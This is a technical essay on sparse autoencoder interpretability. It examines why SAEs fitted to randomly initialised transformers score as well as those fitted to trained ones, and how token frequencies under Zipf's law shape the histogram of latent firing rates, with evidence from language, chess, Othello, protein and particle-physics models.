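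The scoring procedure makes this unsurprising. According to the research group EleutherAI, which developed the software, the related detection test uses activating examples from across the range of a latent's activation strengths and adds twenty random examples on which the latent is silent. The same kind of test can therefore be used for a latent that fires on one token in a hundred and one that fires on one in a hundred thousand. This helps when comparing explanations, but it removes information about how often each latent fires, which a firing-rate histogram records.

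### Why loss recovered does not apply

One common measure of SAE quality has no meaning for a random network. Researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and see how much worse its predictions of the next token become. Let L be the network's normal loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ its loss when zeros replace the activations. The loss recovered is then

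(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

For the main SAE of Bricken and colleagues, this was 79%, because replacing the activations with their reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as removing them did.

The formula assumes that the activations help the network predict, so that L₀ is well above L. A random network's activations don't help, and its loss is no better than the roughly 10.8 that comes from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. Suppose its loss is 10.85 normally, 10.84 with the reconstruction and 10.82 with zeros. The formula gives 67%, although the network predicts nothing useful in any of the three cases. If the loss with the reconstruction changed by 0.02, the result would be 0% or 133%.

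Heap and colleagues therefore treat the measure as meaningful only for the trained network. Because the other measures do not use the network's predictions, they can be compared across all the networks but cannot show whether a network uses the features its SAE has found.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues had expected the trained and randomised networks to produce different kinds of latents despite their similar scores. To check, they measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Take the examples on which the latent fires most strongly, add up its activation on each token type (a distinct entry in the model's vocabulary), and let p_t be the share that falls on type t. The entropy is

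H = −Σ p_t log p_t

Entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one type and grows as the activity spreads over more types. In the trained networks, it rose from layer to layer. In the randomised networks, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth, and in the noise control it was high throughout.

The paper gives details of 16 latents for each version of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. Averaging them shows the pattern:

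| Network | Interpretability score | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step-0 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Trained, with noise for embeddings | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The entropies seem to be rescaled, because latents in the noise control fire on a different token in almost every example and still have values of only about 0.5. The values are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

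Sixteen latents are too few to draw conclusions from the small differences in score between the first four rows. The difference in entropy is much larger. In layers 16 to 28, the lowest entropy among the eight trained latents is 0.41, and the highest among the 24 randomised ones is 0.16. From the earlier to the later layers, the trained network's average score falls from 0.92 to 0.79, while the average for the three randomised networks rises from 0.83 to 0.88.

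High entropy alone does not show that a latent represents something abstract, since latents in the noise control also have high entropy. The trained network differs in that some of its latents combine high entropy with a high score. One latent in layer 20, with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90, fires on parts of celebrities' surnames, including Lena Dunham's and Angelina Jolie's. Across the larger sample of latents, entropy and score were negatively correlated, more weakly in the trained network than in the randomised ones.

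Low entropy is also ambiguous. Bricken and colleagues found that one of their wider SAEs had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to "the", each in a different kind of text. A latent for "the" in physics papers has zero entropy because it fires on a single token type, and so does a latent that fires on every "the". Only the first has to use context, and it may fire a hundred times less often. Entropy can therefore miss some of what training adds.

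### The single-token objection

An obvious objection to the interpretability results is that single-token latents are easy to explain. For example, "fires on the word *vegetables*" is a complete explanation of such a latent. If most of a random network's latents are of this kind, its high score may show only that the test was easy.

The individual latents support this. Of the 48 printed for the three randomised versions of the largest model, six have practically zero entropy, and all six score at least 0.92, including one that fires on the ampersand and scores 1.0. The eight that score below 0.70 all have entropies of at least 0.08.

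The explanations are also unreliable. All five examples printed for one latent in layer 28 of the trained network are about Procter & Gamble, but its explanation is "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", which scores only 0.71. A human reader would probably have written a better one. A latent in a re-randomised network fires on the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez", yet its explanation, "polite expressions of gratitude", scores 0.95. One possible reason is that a language model judging several examples together can detect a repeated token regardless of the explanation.

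A commenter replying to the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* takes a similar view, based on comments by other interpretability researchers. The commenter accepts the results as valid but says that the scoring pipeline partly explains them, and that it is not very surprising for SAEs to learn features of the data rather than of the model.

The objection explains the result but doesn't overturn it. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found something the network learned. If the test gives high scores to single-token latents, that is a good reason to believe them. The objection would be more damaging to the claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks that they don't also find in random ones, but Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that claim, and their entropy results count against it.

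### How far the two studies disagree

The studies' findings mostly agree about both the latents and the scores, though they can sound contradictory. The 2023 paper concluded that training creates richer structure, which is a claim about the latents, while the title of the 2025 paper says only that the scores from automated metrics do not distinguish trained from random transformers.

Part of the confusion comes from Heap and colleagues' statement that automated scores in the 2023 study effectively distinguished random from trained networks. They did in the test where Claude judged a latent's effects on the network's predictions. But in the test of when latents fire, which is much closer to fuzzing, the shuffled network had the higher median score. In both studies, a random network matched or beat a trained one on average because it had many easy latents, and a closer look at the latents distinguished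 the two networks.

Heap and colleagues (2025) found that small randomised models scored relatively badly, but Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that a very small one scored well. The reason is unclear because the earlier experiment also differed in other ways, using an L1 penalty, a single layer's neurons, eight billion activation vectors and a different scoring test. The type of data may also matter. In work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on transformers trained on chess games, SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite this work and suggest that language differs because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so sparse structure in the text already lines up with concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

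### What the experiments show about firing rates

Neither paper compares firing-rate histograms from trained and randomised networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* shows histograms only for SAEs on the trained transformer, and Heap and colleagues report neither histograms nor counts of dead latents for any version of Pythia. The comparison would take little compute, since it only requires running each finished SAE over the same text and counting how often each latent fires.

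A comparison of firing rates would have to account for dead latents. The mean firing rate over all latents is fixed, so if half the latents were dead for one version of a Pythia model and none for another, the live latents for the first would fire twice as often on average. The histograms could then peak at different rates solely because different numbers of latents had died. The main SAE of Bricken and colleagues had 4,096 latents, of which 168 never fired in 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

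Without histograms, the main evidence about firing rates is the large number of single-token latents in randomised networks. Such a latent cannot fire more often than its token occurs, so word frequencies probably shape a random network's firing-rate histogram. But entropy alone does not determine a latent's firing rate. Latents for "the" and "vegetables" both have an entropy of zero, even though "the" is far more common.

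Another problem is that the entropy covers only a latent's strongest examples, while the firing rate counts weak and strong firings equally. With TopK, many of the weak firings must fall on other tokens. Suppose every latent in the largest model's SAE fired on only one token type. Each occurrence of a token makes 32 latents fire (as long as that many have positive pre-activations), so each type would need at least 32 latents of its own. The SAE's 262,144 latents could then cover at most 8,192 types, but Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000. Some latents therefore have to fire on several types, however specific their strongest examples look.

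The same argument does not apply to the 2023 experiment, because an SAE with an L1 penalty can use a single latent for a token. Bricken and colleagues observed that the shuffled network's single-token latents fired on the same token even at low strengths. Token frequency therefore predicts the firing rates of those latents better than it predicts the rates of latents in the Pythia SAEs.

It is also unclear whether training should raise or lower the rates. Training can split a common token by context, as with the hundred latents for "the", and give each latent a lower rate. It can also group rare tokens, as the Arabic latent does, and give the group a higher rate than any single member. Suppose that "the" makes up 5% of a text and that 200 equally common Arabic tokens together make up 0.13%. With one latent per token type, the highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 7,700. If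 100 latents share "the" equally and one latent covers all the Arabic tokens, the rates are 0.05% and 0.13%, which differ by a factor of less than three.

If both processes were common, a trained network could have a narrower histogram than a random one, even though its latents represented a greater variety of things. But wide SAEs on random networks may also split common tokens, because random layers mix in information from the surrounding text too. Some of the shuffled network's latents also fired across parts of whole contexts such as code. The published results do not show how often either process occurs in random networks, so they do not establish how training affects the histogram's width.

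## How word frequencies pass through a random network

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its input text still contains common and rare words. The results with shuffled and re-randomised weights suggest that the latents of an SAE fitted to such a network fire on individual tokens. If so, the histogram of their firing rates should be broad, because word frequencies vary widely.

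### From token to latent

Transformers read tokens, so the relevant frequencies are those of tokens rather than words. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, found that each round of merging brings token frequencies closer to Zipf's law with an exponent near 1. The law fits worst for the most common and the rarest tokens. They estimated the exponents by fitting straight lines, which is a poor way to establish a power law, but this argument needs only a rough match.

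Every occurrence of a token type starts from the same embedding. Before training, the embeddings are random vectors, and random vectors in many dimensions are almost orthogonal. In n dimensions, the cosine similarity between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.036 for n = 768. The most similar pair among 50,000 such embeddings would have a similarity of only about 0.2.

Random layers do little to mix up the types. The feed-forward part of a layer handles each position separately, so equal inputs give equal outputs whatever the weights are. Attention adds information from other positions, which differs between occurrences, so a type's activation vectors form a cloud around a common centre. If attention averages over 100 unrelated vectors of equal length, the average is only about a tenth as long as each vector, so the cloud stays small. The residual stream also carries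 the original embedding forward. The size of the clouds depends on the size of the weights and the number of layers.

An SAE can then detect a type with one latent. Suppose that all embeddings have length one and that a latent's encoder direction equals the embedding of "vegetables". Its pre-activation is 1 on that token and between −0.1 and 0.1 on more than 99% of other types. With a threshold of 0.5, the latent fires on every "vegetables" and on nothing else, even if attention blurs the vectors somewhat. Such latents also reduce the loss more when they detect common types, because the loss is an average over tokens. An error on a type that makes up 1% of the text adds 1,000 times as much to the loss as an equal error on one that makes up 0.001%.

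More generally, let f_t be the frequency of type t, and let q_jt be the share of its occurrences on which latent j fires. The latent's firing rate is

p_j = Σ_t f_t q_jt

This holds for any SAE on any network. In the simplest picture of a random network, q_jt is 1 for a single type and 0 for all others, so p_j equals that type's f_t. Since the text determines the f_t, training can change the rates only by changing the q_jt.

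### The histogram that Zipf's law predicts

Take the earlier idealised vocabulary again, now as 50,000 token types with s = 1, and give each type one latent. The frequency of rank r is C/r, and since the frequencies add up to 1,

C = 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000) ≈ 0.088

The type of rank 1,000, for example, has a frequency of about 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. Grouping the latents into bands a factor of ten wide gives the histogram:

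| Ranks | Firing rates | Latents | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 8.8 × 10⁻² to 9.7 × 10⁻³ | 9 | 25% |
| 10–99 | 8.8 × 10⁻³ to 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 90 | 21% |
| 100–999 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 900 | 20% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000–50,000 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 40,001 | 14% |

The slope follows from counting. A type has a frequency of at least p if its rank is at most C/p, so the number of latents with rates between p and 10p is

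C/p − C/(10p) = 0.9 C/p

Dividing p by ten multiplies this number by ten. If the vertical axis is logarithmic too, the histogram is a straight line with slope −1. For other exponents s, the slope is −1/s, so with s = 1.2 each band holds about 6.8 times as many latents as the one above it.

On the usual plot, where only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the bars rise steeply towards the left and stop abruptly at 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, with no peak in the middle. Token frequencies alone can make the histogram wide, but they can't produce that peak.

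When rare word types share latents, they can add a cluster near the middle of the histogram of firing rates. Suppose an SAE has only 10,000 latents. Each of the 8,000 most common types has its own latent, and the other 2,000 latents each represent 21 of the remaining 42,000 types, grouped by similar frequency. No single-type latent fires less often than about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The shared latents fire at rates between 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. About 2,000 single-type latents already fire at rates in that range, so the shared latents double the number there.

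Token types share latents differently in a TopK SAE, because k latents fire on every token. Suppose that each type always activates the same 32 latents, chosen at random from the 262,144 in the SAE for the largest Pythia model. Each latent then responds to about six types on average, and its rate is the sum of their frequencies. When this sum is large, most of it usually comes from one common type, so the upper part of the histogram keeps its slope of −1 but contains 32 times as many latents. At the lower end, adding several rare types together leaves fewer latents with the very lowest rates. In real SAEs, the active latents are not random, but the example shows that token frequencies can shape a latent's firing rate even when the latent is not specific to one token.

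### Why a linear map keeps the frequencies

Heap and colleagues consider two reasons why an SAE might find sparse structure in a random network. The input may already have that structure, which the network preserves, or the network may strengthen or even create it.

Their argument for preservation starts with an input that is a sum of sparse features. Let z be the list of feature values, D a matrix whose columns are the features' directions, and ε a small amount of Gaussian noise:

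x = Dz + ε

Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The linear map W changes the feature directions from the columns of D to those of WD, and it changes the shape of the noise, but it leaves z the same. A feature that was active on 0.1% of inputs is still active on 0.1% of them, so the map preserves every frequency exactly. However, an SAE may no longer be able to find the features, because W may shrink one direction until the noise hides it, or turn two directions until they nearly coincide.

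Token embeddings are a special case in which the columns of D are the embeddings and z is 1 in the current token's entry and 0 elsewhere. The argument then holds even for a nonlinear network, because any fixed function maps each embedding to one output vector, which occurs as often as the token does. Nonlinearity matters when several features are active together, because the network's output is then no longer the sum of its outputs for each feature alone.

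To test that case, Heap and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of three features from the heavy-tailed Lomax distribution and projected them into two dimensions. With their settings, half of a feature's values exceed 1 and 1% exceed 99, so one feature is often much larger than the others and the points spread out along three arms. They then passed the points through a randomly initialised two-layer ReLU network. The arms remained, with fewer points between them than before, which suggested that the network might sharpen sparse structure as well as preserve it.

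The arms survive because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so every straight ray from the origin becomes another straight ray. But the example provides little evidence about frequencies. Lomax values are never exactly zero, so each feature has a firing rate of 100%, and all three have the same distribution.

### Preserving structure or creating it

Heap and colleagues also ran a larger experiment in which features do switch off. They placed 512 ground-truth features in 256 dimensions and activated an average of five per sample. As a control, they drew Gaussian vectors with the same mean and standard deviation. They passed both kinds of data through a random two-layer ReLU network and fitted L1-penalized SAEs to the inputs and outputs, using ten random seeds.

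On the inputs, SAEs with enough latents recovered the planted directions almost perfectly for a suitable range of penalties. The outputs have no known directions to compare with, so the team measured how sparse an SAE's latents could be for a given share of explained variance.

The data with planted features allowed much sparser reconstructions than the Gaussian data before passing through the random network, but only slightly sparser ones afterward. The network's outputs seemed fairly sparse regardless of the inputs.

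The paper then tested GloVe word vectors, which represent each word by the words that appear near it in text. The gap between these vectors and their Gaussian controls was smaller than the gap in the planted data, and passing both through a random network made them easier to reconstruct sparsely. The paper describes the same procedure for Pythia's embedding matrices, but the plotted results are for GloVe vectors of 50 to 300 dimensions.

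In one sense, these results support the idea that the network creates sparse features, because Gaussian inputs have none for it to preserve. However, a sparser reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean that the network has created features. Random weight matrices stretch some directions more than others, which concentrates the variance in fewer dimensions. For evenly spread Gaussian inputs and a network of this size, the effective number of dimensions (D in the earlier formula for uneven noise) falls from 256 to about 140, by a rough calculation. When fewer dimensions carry most of the variance, an SAE needs fewer active latents to explain a given share of it.

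Heap and colleagues' noise control is also evidence against full transformers creating much sparsity. They had speculated that Gaussian noise would become sparser and easier to reconstruct as it passed through the layers, but the control's reconstruction error tended to rise with depth, while the other networks' error fell. The comparison is imperfect because the control's layers were trained. Heap and colleagues leave open which process matters more in random transformers.

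Word frequencies can affect the histogram of latent firing rates only if the network's activations preserve information about which token is present. A network could turn Gaussian noise into something sparse, but nothing would make the resulting latents fire as often as "the" or "vegetables" appears in text.

Neither experiment directly tests whether a wide range of frequencies survives a random network. The planted data have a setting meant to make later features rarer, but in the published code it has almost no effect. The code draws correlated normal values with a standard deviation of about 23 and converts them into probabilities with a formula for a standard deviation of 1. It then raises the probabilities to a power to make features rarer, but nearly all of them are so close to 0 or 1 that this barely changes them. By this calculation, one feature is active on about 2% of samples and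 the other 511 on about 1% each. The GloVe data contain each word once, so "the" counts no more than the rarest entry. A direct test would repeat each embedding as often as its token occurs, pass the vectors through random layers, and compare the latents' firing rates with the token frequencies.

### Trained networks follow common tokens too

Token frequencies also influence SAEs on trained networks. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a published set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens. For common pairs of tokens, the figure was almost 70%.

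Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to an imbalance in the training data. Some short sequences of tokens occur more than a million times as often as others, so the SAE reduces its average error most by reconstructing the common ones well. Common tokens had lower reconstruction error than rare ones and activated fewer latents. In their account, the most common tokens get latents of their own while rarer tokens with related meanings share one, much as in the example with 10,000 latents.

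Activations in a trained network also stay close to the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the activation at the end of each of 38,000 prompts with the activations that single tokens produce on their own. More than 20% of the time, the closest match was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one, such as the same word capitalized differently. This held at every layer, and even for Gemma 2B, which has about 256,000 token types.

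To predict what individual latents respond to, each token was presented to GPT-2 on its own. At layer 8, 76% of the latents responded to at least one token. For 39% of these (about 30% of all latents), the test correctly predicted the token that activates the latent most, and for 66% (about 50% of all latents) it predicted at least one of the tokens that activate it. A minority of latents did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings.

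A latent that responds to a token on its own may not fire on every occurrence of that token. For example, a latent for "keep" might fire when the word follows "to" but not when it follows "castle". The test shows that q_jt in the formula for p_j is probably above zero but does not measure its size, so the percentages do not translate directly into firing rates.

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy was a lookup table, which adds a learned vector l_t for the current token t to the SAE's reconstruction:

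x̂ = W_d f + b_d + l_t

The latents then no longer have to reconstruct what all occurrences of a token have in common. With the table, fewer than 5% of latents responded to any single token, and the SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. Raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from scored 20 latents per SAE for complexity, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meanings). The average rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for one design and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another, but 20 latents per SAE are too few for the exact numbers to mean much.

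Comparing SAEs with and without the table would test how much of a trained network's histogram comes from token identity. If single-token latents produce most of the histogram's spread, the two kinds of SAE should have clearly different histograms at the same L0 and number of latents. Dooms and Wilhelm do not report firing-rate histograms, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The frequencies of latents can roughly follow Zipf's law even when most latents are not tied to particular words. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted TopK SAEs to models trained for text search and treated each latent as a word in an artificial vocabulary. For one model, the latents' frequencies across a large collection of passages were roughly Zipfian, though the curve was less steep than for real words. About a third of the latents responded to particular words, 10% to narrow concepts, and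 the rest to broad topics.

The curve might be flatter partly because search systems often record only whether a term appears in a document, not how many times. A latent that fires on 5% of tokens will appear in about 95% of 60-token passages if its firings are independent, so further increases in its rate hardly change the count. Clavié and colleagues conclude that search models learn a vocabulary with word-like statistics. They tested a language model without search training, and it retrieved documents much less well, but that result concerns usefulness. They did not measure frequencies in a random network, where consistent embeddings alone might produce a similar curve.

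### Board games

If word frequencies are responsible for the broad histograms, then networks that read something other than words should behave differently. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, fitted SAEs to transformers that predict moves in chess and Othello, and to copies with random weights. Their measures depend on properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Coverage takes the latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores, which combine how often a detector is right with how many cases it catches. Board reconstruction uses only latents that indicate a property with at least 95% precision, and scores how well they recover the whole position. Both run from 0 to 1:

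| SAE fitted to | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

This is strong evidence that training creates the representation of the board. The input lists only the moves, so a network has to combine many of them to work out where the pieces are. But the measures don't count latents that detect only the latest move. Karvonen and colleagues noticed many latents in the trained networks that reflect surface properties such as particular tokens, and the random networks may have had more.

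Karvonen and colleagues took activations only from the token just before white's move. In chess notation such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", that token is always punctuation or a space, so the latents cannot distinguish moves by that token. In Othello, it is the square black has just played, which reveals something about the board. This may partly explain why the random Othello network has higher coverage than the random chess network, although the Othello properties are also more common, which makes high F1 scores easier to reach.

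Othello would make a good test of the frequency mechanism. Four of the 64 squares are occupied at the start, and players fill each of the others at most once. In a game that fills the board, each token therefore occurs once in 60 moves, or about 1.7% of the time. Latents that detect single moves should form a narrow peak near that rate, rather than the long slope that text produces. Karvonen and colleagues report no firing-rate histograms, so their results bear on interpretability but do not test this prediction.

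### Proteins

Protein language models read chains of amino acids, with one token per amino acid. The 20 standard types range in frequency from about 1% for tryptophan to about 10% for leucine. If each type had one latent, the histogram of firing rates would span about one power of ten.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) fitted SAEs with 10,240 latents to each layer of ESM-2, a small protein model, and of a copy with the values shuffled within each weight matrix and bias. They counted a latent as a match if its F1 score was above 0.5 for an annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database of known biological features such as binding sites. The trained model had up to 2,548 matching latents per layer and the shuffled one had none, although hundreds of the shuffled model's latents matched individual amino acids.

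The pattern resembles the one in language models, where random networks keep single-token latents but lose more abstract ones. Which latents a study finds also depends on what it counts. Simon and Zou would have missed the shuffled model's amino-acid latents if they had counted only biological annotations, and Karvonen and colleagues may have missed similar latents because they counted only properties of the board.

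The F1 scores also put a limit on firing rates. Suppose an amino acid makes up a share f of the tokens and a latent fires on a smaller share r. The two can overlap on at most r of the tokens, so

F1 ≤ 2r / (r + f)

For a latent's F1 score on an amino acid to exceed 0.5, the latent's firing rate must be more than a third of the amino acid's frequency. A latent that matches tryptophan must therefore fire on at least about 0.3% of tokens, and one that matches leucine on at least about 3%. This calculation assumes that Simon and Zou count each amino acid as a separate case. They sometimes ignored weak firings, but including those can only raise the rate. These minimum rates are the most direct evidence from a randomised network that latents' firing rates reflect token frequencies, though they cover only latents that match an amino acid.

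By the same reasoning, each of these latents must fire on more than a third of its amino acid's occurrences. With hundreds of latents for only 20 amino acids, many must fire on the same tokens. In this model, at least, randomness produced a good deal of duplication, which adds latents at the frequent end of the histogram that represent nothing new.

The matches leave most of the 10,240 latents unexplained. Some may be dead, and others may respond to short sequences, because random attention mixes in information from neighbouring positions. If neighbouring amino acids were independent, sequences of three would have frequencies between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. The histogram of firing rates for a random protein model could then span several powers of ten, even though there are only 20 amino acids. Combinations of moves could widen the histogram for a random Othello model in the same way.

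## Trained networks with random, shuffled or ablated inputs

A randomised network still receives ordinary text, so word frequencies can shape the histogram of its SAE latents' firing rates. The opposite control keeps the trained weights but changes the network's input, or changes its activations before SAE training. These controls can show which parts of the histogram depend on real text and real activations. They also help determine whether the dense latents at one end and the ultralow-density cluster at the other come from the network or the SAE.

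### Noise in place of token embeddings

Heap and colleagues kept all of Pythia's trained layers but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise, drawing every entry from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This breaks the link between a word and its vector, which random weights leave in place. The earlier formula for firing rates, p_j = Σ_t f_t q_jt, shows the consequence. With fresh noise, the chance that latent j fires cannot depend on the token type, so q_jt is the same number q_j for every type. The frequencies f_t add up to 1, which leaves

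p_j = q_j Σ_t f_t = q_j

Word frequencies drop out completely. Any spread in the histogram has to come from the trained layers, the architecture or the SAE.

The control's design almost guarantees near-chance interpretability scores and high token entropy. A latent might respond reliably to some pattern in the noise, but the model that writes the explanations receives only the text, which is unrelated to the noise. The control is therefore a good check that the scoring method doesn't give meaningless latents high scores, but it is much weaker evidence of what training adds.

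Heap and colleagues suggest that Gaussian vectors are the hardest to reconstruct because they are the least structured for a given mean and variance. A rough calculation supports this. If noise is equally strong in all 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the best-matching 32 of 49,152 latents with random directions can explain only about a third of its variance. For the largest Pythia model, with 4,096 dimensions and 262,144 latents, the best-matching 32 can explain about a tenth. These figures apply only at the input, because the trained layers reshape the noise.

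Nobody seems to have published the firing-rate histogram for this control, but we can predict its shape by the same reasoning. At the input, the noise has the same variance in every direction, so the latents should fire at similar rates and the histogram should have a narrow peak near k divided by the width. Each trained layer stretches some directions more than others, so the histogram should widen with depth.

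### What other scrambles preserve

Noise embeddings remove everything about the text at once. Other scrambles are more selective:

| Scramble | What it preserves | What it destroys | Predicted histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise for each embedding | The trained layers | All information about the text | Narrow at first, wider in later layers |
| Tokens in random order | Word frequencies | Phrases and grammar | Single-token latents stay in place, context latents move left |
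| Each activation coordinate permuted across samples | The distribution of values in each coordinate | Covariance between coordinates, and the link to tokens | Rates reflect single coordinates and Gaussian-like sums |
| Gaussian vectors with matched mean and covariance | The variance in every direction | Heavy tails, clusters and the link to tokens | Roughly lognormal, with dense latents on the strongest axes |

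No published study appears to have fitted SAEs to a language model's activations on shuffled tokens, or to Gaussian surrogates with matched covariance, so the last column contains predictions. The Gaussian controls in the toy experiments of Heap and colleagues matched only the mean and standard deviation.

Shuffling the tokens leaves every f_t unchanged but alters the q_jt. Suppose tokens A and B each make up 0.1% of a corpus, and B follows A a tenth of the time. A latent that fires on every B has a rate of 10⁻³, and one that fires only on B after A has a rate of 10⁻⁴. If a researcher shuffles the whole corpus and runs the same SAE again, the first latent should stay at 10⁻³ while the second falls to about 10⁻⁶. Shuffling within each document is milder. It keeps words on the same topic together, so a latent for "the" in physics papers might still fire.

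A different experiment is to fit a new SAE to the shuffled text. Latents that detect phrases would be of little use there, so the new SAE's histogram of firing rates should move towards the one predicted from word frequencies alone. In both experiments, the network's activations may be abnormal for reasons other than missing context, because shuffled text is unlike its training data.

Permuting coordinates means putting the activation vectors in the rows of a table and shuffling each column separately. Each coordinate keeps its mean, its variance and any heavy tail, but each row now mixes numbers from many tokens. A latent that depends on a single coordinate would fire as often as before, while one that adds up many coordinates would be summing unrelated numbers. Such sums are close to Gaussian, so the Gaussian formula for firing rates should describe the second kind of latent fairly well.

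To test firing rates, the shuffle has to come before the SAE. Permuting each latent's values afterwards would change which latents fire together but leave every firing rate unchanged, so it can't serve as a null model for the rates. Neuroscientists use a similar method as a null model for co-activation. *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for studying networks of neurons, shifts each neuron's recording by a different amount of time, which preserves the neuron's distribution of firing rates but breaks its coordination with other neurons.

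A Gaussian surrogate is x = μ + Σ^(1/2) g, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the real activations and g is a vector of independent standard normal variables. For any fixed encoder direction, a latent's pre-activations have the same mean and variance on surrogate and real data. If its firing rate differs between the two, it differs because the real activations are not Gaussian.

A difference between real and scrambled data shows little if the scrambling destroys a lot of structure. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, rejects a shuffling test for this reason. The test shuffled a physical quantity across the points of a grid, which destroyed its smoothness, so every quantity in the data passed. The paper instead compares each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. Similarly, a language model's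 histogram of firing rates will almost certainly differ from that of a Gaussian surrogate, and word frequencies alone could explain the difference. A match would be more informative, because it would mean that the property being tested doesn't depend on the structure that the scrambling destroyed.

### A coordinate permutation in particle physics

The coordinate permutation has at least one published use, in a network that reads particles and not words. Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, studied a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. They fitted TopK SAEs with 1,024 or 4,096 latents to its 128-entry activation vectors, and did the same for an untrained copy and for permuted activations:

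| | Trained | Untrained | Permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance left unexplained | 0.006–0.065 | 0.006–0.037 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Latents that recur with another random seed | 1–9% | 0.1–4.8% | up to 32% |
| Latents that pass a test of causal effect | 7.5% | 0.27% | 0.37% |
| Latents that match known physical quantities | 14.8% | 0.05% | 4.1% |

The last two rows are for the later of two layers and count only latents that fire on at least one token in 10,000. These rows show a clear effect of training. Reconstruction shows no clear effect, much as in Pythia.

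Surprisingly, the scrambled data in the second row gave more repeatable latents than real data. Neeraj and Sarkar attribute this to latents that line up with single coordinates. When the coordinates are independent, the coordinate axes are the natural directions for a sparse description, and every SAE can find them from any starting point. A latent that recurs across seeds therefore need not represent anything the network has learned.

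These results do not establish how permutation affects a histogram of firing rates, because Neeraj and Sarkar compared each trained latent with control latents that fire at similar rates. This matching is sensible when testing for causal effects, but it removes differences in rate from the comparison.

### Removing the subspace of the dense latents

Another way to alter the input is to delete part of each activation vector and fit a new SAE to the rest. Sun and colleagues did this to find out whether dense latents are by-products of SAE training. They fitted a TopK SAE to the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer of a small Google model, and took the SAE's dense latents. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace as those latents, the ablation replaces each activation x with

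x′ = x − UUᵀx

They then fitted a second SAE to the ablated activations. For comparison, they fitted a third SAE after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, fitted each SAE on a billion tokens, and measured firing rates on 100 million.

At both widths, removing the dense subspace left "virtually no dense latents" in the new SAE, far fewer than in the original or in the SAE with the non-dense ablation. Sun and colleagues plot the distributions without stating the counts, but their figures for a different SAE at the same layer, also with about 16,000 latents, give an idea of the scale. In that SAE, 21 latents made up 20% of the dense ones, so about 105 latents, or 0.6%, were dense. These can span at most 105 of the model's 2,304 dimensions.

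No new dense latents appeared in the remaining dimensions, as they should have if SAE training produced them from any data. This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations. Since k fixes the mean firing rate, the less frequent latents must have fired more often to make up for the missing dense ones. The number of dense latents also levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps, so they are not a result of training for too long.

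However, the comparison matches the number of latents removed but not the variance removed, and high variance alone can make a latent dense. With Gaussian activations, a latent fires on more than 10% of tokens if its threshold is less than 1.28 times its standard deviation. If the threshold is 4 and a typical standard deviation is 1, a dense latent needs a standard deviation of at least 3.1, or nearly ten times the typical variance. Removing the few directions with that much variance would eliminate the dense latents even in pure noise. A stricter comparison would remove non-dense directions that carry as much variance in total.

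The geometry of dense latents is ambiguous for the same reason. Sun and colleagues found that they tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. They score each latent i by

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

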